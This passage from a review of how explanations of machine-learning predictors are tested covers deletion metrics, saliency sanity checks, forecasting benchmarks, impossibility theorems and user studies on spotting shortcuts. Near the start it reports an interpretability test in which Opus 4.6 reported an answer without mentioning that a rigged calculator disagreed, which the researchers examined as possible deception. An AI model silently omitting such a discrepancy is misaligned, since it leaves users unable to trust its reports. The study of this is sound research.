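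Internal evidence can also make a result look less alarming. In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception about the tool. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had computed its answer in advance. It is less certain that the model had no plan to deceive, because the descriptions can miss things.

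In the most convincing case, the researchers could check the explanation against the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before it began, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

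## Checking whether an explanation is true of the predictor

To check an explanation, researchers usually work out what the predictor should do if the explanation is true, and then see whether it does that. They can seldom check by searching the training data, as they did for Opus 4.6. Each test of the predictor's behavior depends on an assumption that can fail, and two such tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

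### Removing the features an explanation ranks highly

The most common tests remove part of the input and record how the output changes. Suppose an explanation of a text classifier selects a set of words R, called a rationale. (If the explanation is a list of attributions, the tester usually takes the highest-ranked words.) Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted class given the full text, p(R) for its probability when only the rationale is left, and p(x∖R) for its probability when the rationale is deleted. Then

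sufficiency gap = p(x) − p(R)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

A small gap means that the selected words are enough to support the prediction. A high comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on them. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, also allow for the output on a blank input, p(0). As long as the other outputs lie between p(0) and p(x), their formulas reduce to

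normalised sufficiency = (p(R) − p(0)) / (p(x) − p(0))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x∖R)) / (p(x) − p(0))

A made-up classifier of film reviews gives a blank text a 0.50 probability of being positive. It adds 0.30 if the text contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and 0.15 if it contains "recommend". A review with all three words gets 0.95.

| Rationale | Output with only this word | Output without this word | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
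|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0 |
| recommend | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

"Excellent" is the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves "superb" in place and the prediction doesn't change. Someone who ran only the deletion test would conclude that "excellent" played no part in the prediction.

Both tests, like LIME, assume that the predictor's outputs are informative even on unrealistic inputs, such as a review cut down to three words. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy called ROAR, which retrains the predictor on the altered inputs after each removal. But the retrained predictor is a different model, and it may have learned to use features that the original ignored. The paper also reports a criticism that removal tests favour explainers that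 blank out features in the same way as the test does.

Scores from these tests can also rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT, a language model, to classify reviews from one source, then tested five attribution methods on reviews from that source and two others. In many cases the scores were higher on the new sources, although they had expected the explanations to be less faithful there. The scores below are normalised comprehensiveness scores for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift is an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, and the random baseline ranks the words by chance.

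| Reviews used for testing | Classifier's F1 score | DeepLift | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST (film reviews) | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's score rose by up to 0.07, but so did the score for deleting random words. Apparently, the classifier's outputs changed more easily on the new reviews, whichever words were deleted. In another pair of sources, random ranking scored 0.27, higher than both DeepLift (0.25) and the classifier's attention weights (0.22). Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on new data only if it scores above the random baseline. One method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, scored above that baseline on every pair of sources.

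### Predictors whose workings are known

If researchers know how a predictor works, they can check whether an explanation of it is correct. A tester can start with a single feature and build up, and even the simplest test is useful. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that the standard LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients for regression problems, with opposite signs. A programmer who reads the obvious copy gets the wrong sign for every coefficient. To guard against this, they run LIME on a predictor whose output is known to rise with one feature and check that the feature's coefficient is positive.

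An explanation method that works on a simple predictor may not work on a complicated one. A linear explainer, for example, will describe a linear predictor perfectly, however badly it handles interactions. Failures are more informative than successes, since a method that is wrong about a simple predictor is unlikely to be right about a network. Tests of explanations can be checked on simple predictors too. Selbæk and Hammer cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several widely used fidelity measures gave incorrect scores even on transparent models.

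### Randomising the predictor

A saliency map is an image that shows the attribution for each pixel of a photograph. These maps often highlight the object in the photograph, which makes them look right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

Their argument starts from a linear function, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An explanation based on gradients (how fast the output changes with each input) gives the two weights, so new weights produce a new explanation. For a network, they replace the trained weights with random ones and compare the explanation maps before and after. They do this for the whole network, for successive layers starting from the output, and for one layer at a time. They also train a network on randomly assigned labels, which have no real relationship to the inputs.

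Most of the methods did badly, and according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two fully passed. Many of the others produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero even for a network that was trained on random labels and so could do no better than guess. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed much the same even after the whole network was randomised, so they evidently show more about the photograph than about the network.

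A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLift, does respond to random weights. For several methods, the study left out a final step that multiplies the result by the pixel values. Black pixels have a value of zero, so after that step a white digit on a black background would appear in the map whatever the weights were. The step can therefore make a method fail the check.

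Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. A method that scrambled the network's weights into meaningless numbers would also pass, because it would give a different map for each set of weights.

### Forecasting the predictor's outputs

Someone who understands how a predictor works should be able to forecast what it will do. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets a person or another model make such forecasts.

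Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the predictor's answers, and then guessed its answers for seven new images. Some participants also got explanations while studying. Nobody got explanations for the new images, since an explanation can give away the answer without teaching anything about the predictor. The score was agreement with the predictor, whether or not the predictor was right. These are averages over the three rounds:

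| Task | No explanations | Map that ignores the predictor | Highest-scoring explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a predictor that relies on the background | 62% | 59% | 82% (Grad-CAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% (Saliency) |

Explanations helped with the dogs and the leaves but not with the foxes. The researchers suggest that saliency maps show which parts of an image the predictor uses, but not which features of those parts matter. When two animals look alike, someone who knows that the ears matter still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. The highlighted parts did look more alike in the fox images.

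They also measured faithfulness with a deletion test, but the scores did not predict which methods helped people. Some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. The scores could still be right, because an accurate explanation can be too hard to use. Sun (2026), in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities for this reason. A false explanation can also be useful. The hypothetical surrogate that looked up patient IDs gives false reasons, but anyone who used it would forecast the predictor's outputs perfectly.

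#### ALMANACS

Studies with people are slow and expensive. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, replaced the people with GPT-4 and tested explanations of two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The benchmark works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes templates for yes-or-no questions on 12 subjects, such as hiring decisions and power-seeking. Each template has five blanks with 15 possible phrases for each. The researchers keep the 15 hardest templates per subject.
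2. The language model answers 500 training questions and 50 test questions from each template. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so copying the answers to similar questions is not enough.
3. An explainer adds an explanation to each training answer.
4. For each test question, GPT-4 reads the ten most similar training questions with their answers and explanations. It then estimates the probability that the language model will answer "yes".

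The questions have no correct answers, because otherwise GPT-4 could forecast a competent model by working out the answers itself. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability y and the forecast ŷ:

KL = y · log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

A perfect forecast scores 0. With natural logarithms, forecasting 60% when the true probability is 80% scores 0.09, which is close to the averages that Mills and colleagues found:

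| Explanation | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own account of its reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words ranked by Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. No method reliably improved on giving GPT-4 the answers alone, though there were gains on single subjects. For example, similar questions with different answers lowered the score on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15 for the smaller model. The poor average for the larger model's own reasoning comes mostly from situational awareness, where the score rose from 0.12 to 0.27. Without that subject, the average is about the same as with no explanation.

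To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues also tested it on a linear model whose workings they knew. It could use good ones, since its score went from 0.54 with no explanation to 0.30 with a vague description of the model and 0.16 with the actual weights (lower is better). Ten people who did part of the benchmark also did no better overall with any method, although some explanations helped them with the hiring questions.

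Both the explained models and the reader date from 2023, and a stronger reader might get more from the same explanations. Some later results are more encouraging, such as the forecasts about hints made by Li and colleagues' copy of Qwen3-8B, but that copy did not produce an explanation that anyone else could use to make those forecasts.

### Rebuilding the predictor from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose testing an explanation without human readers, by turning it into a predictor and measuring how well it reproduces the original predictor. They apply this test to SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve for each feature, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE). PDP sets the feature to one value in every record, averages the predictor's outputs, and repeats this for other values. ALE adds up the changes in output over short intervals of the feature,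 using only the records in each interval.

The construction has four steps:

1. Compute the explanation on the training data.
2. Turn it into one curve cⱼ per feature, shifted to average zero. PDP and ALE already provide curves. For SHAP, sort the records into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the attributions in each bin. For LIME, first multiply each local slope by the difference between the feature's value and its mean, then do the same.
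3. For a new input, read the value off each curve and add the results: g(x) = α₀ + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ).
4. Calculate R² between g and the original predictor on data that the explanation has not used.

Only the constant α₀ depends on the target. A flexible model trained on the curves would probably score higher, but it could do so by correcting a bad explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer warn against the shortcut of checking SHAP attributions by averaging their totals for nearby records to estimate a new output. SHAP fixes each total in advance, so this check only averages the predictor's own outputs. Invented attributions with the right totals would get the same score.

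#### The most an additive explanation can recover

An additive function is a constant plus a separate function of each feature. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves has the lowest mean squared error of all additive functions. The reason is that any predictor with finite variance then splits into a constant, a part for each feature and parts for the interactions. An interaction part averages to zero when any single feature is held at a fixed value. It is therefore uncorrelated with every additive function, and no additive function can reproduce any of it. The share that can be recovered is

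R²(add) = 1 − Var(interaction parts) / Var(f)

For example, let f = 2x + y + xy, where x and y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The three terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 4, 1 and 1, so the total variance is 6. Averaging f over y gives the PDP curve for x, which is 2x, and averaging over x gives the curve for y, which is y. Their sum, 2x + y, leaves out only the interaction xy, so it recovers 5/6 of the variance, or about 83%, which is the most any additive explanation can recover.

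This limit also applies to SHAP, even though its attributions add up exactly for each record. At x = 1 and y = 1, f is 4, and the attributions are 2.5 for x and 1.5 for y, because SHAP splits the interaction equally between them. The rebuilt predictor must use the same attribution for x = 1 at every value of y. Averaged over the other feature, the attributions are 2 for x and 1 for y, so the rebuilt output is 3 rather than 4.

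When the features are dependent, the limit no longer holds. Suppose y always equals x and both follow a normal distribution. Then f is 3x + x², a function of one variable, and an additive explanation can recover all of it. The PDP curves are still 2x and y, because the method varies each feature on its own. They sum to 3x, which recovers 9/11 of the variance, or 82%. Interventional SHAP gives the curves 2x + x²/2 and y + y²/2, apart from constants. These sum to 3x + x², which recovers all of the variance.

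The theorem also implies that multiplying the curves by fitted weights cannot help when the features are independent. If it does help, the features are probably dependent, or the curves have the wrong scale for some other reason.

#### Results on synthetic and real data

Selbæk and Hammer tested these predictions on nine synthetic designs, each with eight features and 2,000 records. Five designs had independent features and different amounts of interaction, and the other four had correlated features. The predictors were random forests, gradient boosting (another way of combining trees), neural networks and support vector machines. With independent features, fitted weights lowered R² by 1.5% to 4.1% for random forests and changed it by at most 0.4% for the other three kinds. With a correlation of 0.85, fitted weights raised R² by 59% for neural networks but only 3.9% for random forests. The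 researchers suspect, but did not test, that PDP evaluates the predictor on combinations of features that hardly ever occur, where neural networks, unlike forests, can give extreme outputs.

The 13 real datasets cover subjects such as wine quality, spam and heart disease, and have between 270 and 8,192 records. These are the average R² values against the original predictors:

| Explanation | Curves added as they are | Curve values shuffled | Curves with fitted weights |
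|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling assigns each curve's values to different feature values. The scores then fall below zero, which is worse than always guessing the predictor's average output, so the test is sensitive to the explanation's content.

SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, but PDP was slightly better on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005. The ranking therefore depends on whether the features are independent, as in the example where y equals x. Fitted weights reduce SHAP's lead from 0.096 to 0.018, so much of that lead comes from the scale of the curves. LIME gains the most from fitted weights because its software shrinks the coefficients.

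Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its figures support. Selbæk and Hammer say that leaving the weights unfitted lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of tabular data. On their own real data, fitting the weights raised PDP's score from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. They also say that a control that bins the predictor's outputs, without using an explanation, scored lower than every explanation method. With fitted weights, however, the control scored 0.781, higher than LIME's 0.762. They excluded one real dataset because PDP did so badly on it for one kind of predictor that the result dominated the averages.

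Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors against the true outcomes of the classification tasks. The original predictors had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP and 0.900 for an additive model trained directly on the outcomes. They take this as support for combining an accurate black box with explanations, against Rudin's advice to use a readable model. But they attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions, which additive curves leave out. Someone who studied the curves would therefore learn about as much as they would from the additive model, but not why the black box is better.

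#### Tests that favoured damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the measures themselves. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, and counted how often each measure scored the intact version higher. A measure that scored at random would do this 50% of the time.

| Measure | Noise at half the curve's spread | Noise at twice the spread | Shuffled values |
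|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the output changes more when the group's attributions are larger. It did as well as the new test. Infidelity makes small random changes to the input and measures the squared error between the output change implied by the attributions and the actual change. It usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because it responds mainly to the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves.

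Sparseness and complexity measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise tends to inflate some features by chance, which improves both scores by making the explanation look more concentrated. The scores can still help someone choose a readable explanation, but a good score is no evidence that the explanation is true. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never changed would get a perfect score, so max-sensitivity's success here may only mean that noise makes the curves jagged.

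### Reasons for refusing credit

Different explainers also routinely name different features as the reasons for the same prediction, as Krishna and colleagues show in work cited by Selbæk and Hammer. A test of faithfulness may not settle such disagreements, because the result can depend on which test is used. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there are cases where those tests rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

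They argue that this is not due to measurement error. A list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it, and requiring the list to be accurate does not settle which. They describe each test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. The right choices depend on what the explanation is for.

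One example is the adverse action notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and official guidance requires these to accurately describe the factors that the lender's model scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons, with an approved applicant as the baseline.

Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The score is in log-odds, so 4 points multiply the odds of default by about 55. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the interacting problems, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries.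 The same numbers also show how other notices would do on removal tests:

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Points removed by correcting both | Points left if only these two problems remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, short history | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bank's method and a sufficiency test (the last column) both favour the notice in the first row, while a comprehensiveness test (the column before it) favours the second. The difference matters to the applicant because the first notice gives them no reason to check the figure for credit use. If that figure is a reporting error, correcting it would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the problems the notice lists.

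Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank problems by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this rule would give neither problem any weight. They are more definite that the baseline should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to show where an applicant fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this baseline, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. A notice based on that profile could list a feature on which the applicant had already met the standard.

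### Limits on what attributions can show

Two theoretical results show that a better attribution method cannot solve some of these problems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the Rashomon property holds, which means roughly that equally good models can rely on different features.

Suppose a lender's data contain both monthly and yearly income, each with small errors. One model relies mostly on the monthly figure, and another, equally accurate, relies mostly on the yearly one. A faithful importance ranking puts monthly income first for one model and yearly income first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to put one figure above the other. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper proposes an ensemble method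 called DASH. In the income example, averaging over many models would give the two figures about equal importance, which is stable but no longer describes either model. Someone judging one particular predictor would do better to give up stability, since they need to know which figure that predictor relies on most.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result that does apply to a single predictor. It covers methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are complete (the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline) and linear (the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions). If the predictor could be any member of a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how it behaves. This holds for common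 tasks such as identifying spurious features and telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

Suppose a predictor estimates the chance of approval from income alone, and its estimate is 0.3 higher for an applicant who earns $50,000 than for the baseline of $30,000. A complete method must give income an attribution of 0.3, whether the predicted chance keeps rising above $50,000 or peaked at $45,000 and is now falling. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether earning more would help.

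Running the predictor again at $51,000 would answer the question. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly, then evaluating the predictor repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. This can work better than many complex attribution methods. The theorem does not show that attributions always fail, and they may do well on predictors known to be simple. For example, if the predictor is linear in income, an attribution of 0.3 over $20,000 means that another $1,000 adds 0.015.

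## Experiments on choosing predictors and finding shortcuts from explanations

A true explanation may not help someone choose between two predictors or find out what is wrong with one. To test this, researchers have taken predictors with known faults, shown people explanations of the predictors' outputs, and recorded what the people concluded.

### The newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from those about Christianity. One was the classifier described earlier, which relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". They trained the other on the same posts after removing many features that would not help outside the newsgroups. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to measure how well the classifiers worked outside the newsgroups.

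| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the held-out score would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than guessing on the web pages.

The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each person saw explanations of both classifiers side by side for up to six documents, with up to six words per explanation. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy method that keeps removing the word that contributes most until the prediction changes. The researchers chose the documents either at random or with submodular pick, and tested each of the four combinations on 100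 people. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and submodular pick.

No group saw the documents without explanations, so the study does not measure how much the explanations added. Some indirect evidence suggests they added something. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice its serious problems. But the choice between the two classifiers was also easy, because "Posting" plainly has nothing to do with religion and the researchers had already removed many such words from one of the two training sets.

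A second experiment tested whether people could repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten documents, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words, once for each person, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages went up, although the participants did not know these pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, the participants removed about 200 words, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these.

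This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provided, because the researchers measured accuracy on new data, not just which classifier people preferred. But it doesn't show whether people would have found the same words in a plain list of each class's most common words.

### Forests with equal validation scores

The newsgroup classifiers had different held-out scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested pairs of classifiers with equal scores, a case of underspecification, using a program in place of the user.

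The researchers added ten meaningless features to a collection of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. If the classes are equally common, a validation review with one of these features has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the class where that feature is more common. A predictor that used only the ten features could be right on 68% of the validation reviews if all ten were more common in the same class, but on only 50% of the test reviews.

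They then trained random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The program chose between the two forests in four steps:

1. Get explanations of B validation reviews from each forest.
2. Mark any artificial feature in those explanations as untrustworthy.
3. Count the validation predictions that would change, according to the explanation, if the marked features were removed.
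4. Choose the forest with fewer such predictions.

Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick chose the better forest most often. Its advantage over LIME with random picks was large when B was small. A method based on the gradients of a global approximation did only slightly better than guessing.

The program recognised every artificial feature it was shown. The experiment therefore tests whether LIME's explanations mention the features a forest relies on. LIME was already known to do this well for simple predictors. On readable classifiers that used at most ten features per review, it recovered more than 90% of the features they used. A person would also have to realise that a feature was meaningless, but the experiment assumes this.

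Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, repeated the simulation with their own method, CLE, which adds terms for pairs of features to LIME's linear model. CLE and LIME chose the better forest about equally often, and more often than the greedy method did. This check may not be fully independent, because in a related test of single predictions, their scores for the greedy method match those of Ribeiro and colleagues to the decimal, though some are listed under different types of predictor.

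### Huskies and wolves

For a third test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad predictor. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the predictor's answers. The predictor was right about eight and wrong about two, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the predictor and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the ten predictions. Three evaluators read the answers to decide whether each student had mentioned the background.

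| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the predictor | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, although they also had other guesses. After seeing the explanations, most of the others thought of it too, and the students became more certain. Some of the change may have come from being asked twice, since a repeated question can make people suspicious. A control group that saw the ten photographs again without explanations would have shown how much.

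The fall in trust counts as a success only because the predictor was bad. The study had no good predictor for comparison, so it does not show whether explanations would also have made the students distrust one.

### Belief bias

In the newsgroup test, people could succeed by choosing the classifier whose words looked sensible. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) examines what happens when this strategy fails. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its content is instead of by its logic. For example, "if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats.

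They used three predictors that answer questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage:

- BERT-base, a language model trained for the task, which did well.
- tinyBERT, a smaller model, whose F1 score was about 20 points lower.
- A copy of BERT-base trained to follow a silly rule, which was to find the last word of the question and answer with its first occurrence in the passage.

Participants saw the words that mattered most to two of these predictors and chose the one that would do better in the wild. The words came from plain gradients or from Integrated Gradients. These are the shares of correct choices:

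| Pair of predictors | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and the silly rule | 89% | 95% |
| BERT-base and tinyBERT | 85% | 52% |

Both methods helped people choose the better predictor in the first pair, where one predictor behaved absurdly. With BERT-base and tinyBERT, people who saw Integrated Gradients explanations chose no better than chance, even though one predictor was much better than the other. A researcher who had tested only the first pair would have concluded that both methods worked.

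The participants' comments suggest why. When they explained how the worse of these two models would fail, they called the highlighted words irrelevant in about half their comments on Integrated Gradients and about 15% of those on plain gradients. González and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients may still be the more faithful method, and that an engineer might make better use of it.

The exact figures need some caution because the 48 participants were divided among four settings, with about 12 in each, so a few people with an unusual strategy could have changed a result noticeably. The highlighted words also often include the answer itself, so some participants may have judged the predictors by their answers and ignored the rest of the explanations. The experiment had no group that saw only the two answers, which would have shown whether the answers alone were enough to judge the predictors.

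A separate experiment with 123 people did have such a control. Participants guessed the predictor's answer to a question, with or without highlighted words, and then saw what it had actually answered. Some passages contained a distractor, a sentence that misleads predictors but not people. This table shows how often the guesses matched the predictor's answers, leaving out each person's first 15 questions:

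| Predictor and passages | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| BERT-base, with distractors | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Silly rule, ordinary | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Silly rule, with distractors | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Without explanations, people never worked out the silly rule, even though they saw the predictor's answer after every question. On ordinary passages they gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the predictor's answer 16% of the time. Explanations helped a lot, but which method helped more depended on the predictor. González and colleagues left the highlights visible during the guessing, whereas Colin and colleagues withheld explanations, so part of the gain may again come from highlights that revealed the answer.

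### Shortcuts in real predictors

Researchers had planted or already knew about the faults described so far, but explanations have also exposed shortcuts in predictors that nobody had designed to be faulty. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites two well-known examples. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. In 2020 DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts and lost accuracy at other hospitals.

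The copyright tag is close to an ideal case for an attribution map because it is small, stays in one place, and plainly has nothing to do with horses. It is also easy to check whether the classifier relies on the tag, by covering it and running the classifier again.

Even without an explanation, testing the X-ray networks at another hospital would have revealed a problem. The explanation adds a reason for the drop in performance, which matters when deciding how to fix the network or whether a third hospital would have the same problem. It is most valuable when no outside data are available, as was the case for COVID-19 in many places early in the pandemic.

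Some shortcuts are harder to see. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner may slightly affect the whole image, in which case no single region would stand out on a map.

These cases show that people can use explanations to find real faults, but not how often they succeed. Researchers publish the shortcuts they find, and nobody can count the ones they missed using the same methods. To estimate a detection rate, someone has to plant faults and hide them from the people looking for them.

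### Whether people reject a faulty predictor

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

They then compared the attribution maps from 15 methods with a map that gave all the credit to the background. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.1. With a more lenient comparison map, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. But the lenient map used each method's own attributions for the empty background, so a method could score well just by treating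 the background the same way in both images. The scores from the first map are better evidence, and they show that most of the methods gave substantial credit to the background.

In a user study, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. These are the median ratings:

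| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said that the maps for the second classifier did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective classifiers from attributions. This seems a little harsh, since with two of the three methods the median was two points lower for the classifier with the shortcut. The conclusion does hold for Integrated Gradients, where the shortcut did not change the median.

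People rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels mainly because they could see that it had named the wrong breed. The maps would not have helped them much, because a network trained with an image's correct label and one trained with a wrong label produced similar maps of that image, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. Participants also relied on the predicted breeds when they rejected a network whose top layer had been reset to random weights. They could judge these predictions because they knew something about dogs. The study does not show how well users would do in a subject where they cannot check the answers and would have to rely more on the explanations.

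### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) separated people who knew what to look for from people who did not. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network relied on such a signal c for class j, they calculated a spurious score:

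score(c, j) = P( the network predicts j after c is added | it did not predict j before )

If a network puts none of 200 hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class, but puts 180 of them there once they carry the tag, its score is 0.90. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

Computing this score doesn't require an explanation method. Someone who already suspects the tag can add it to some images and count how many predictions change, which is faster and more certain than studying maps. Explanations are therefore most needed when nobody suspects the right signal.

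#### Detection and false alarms

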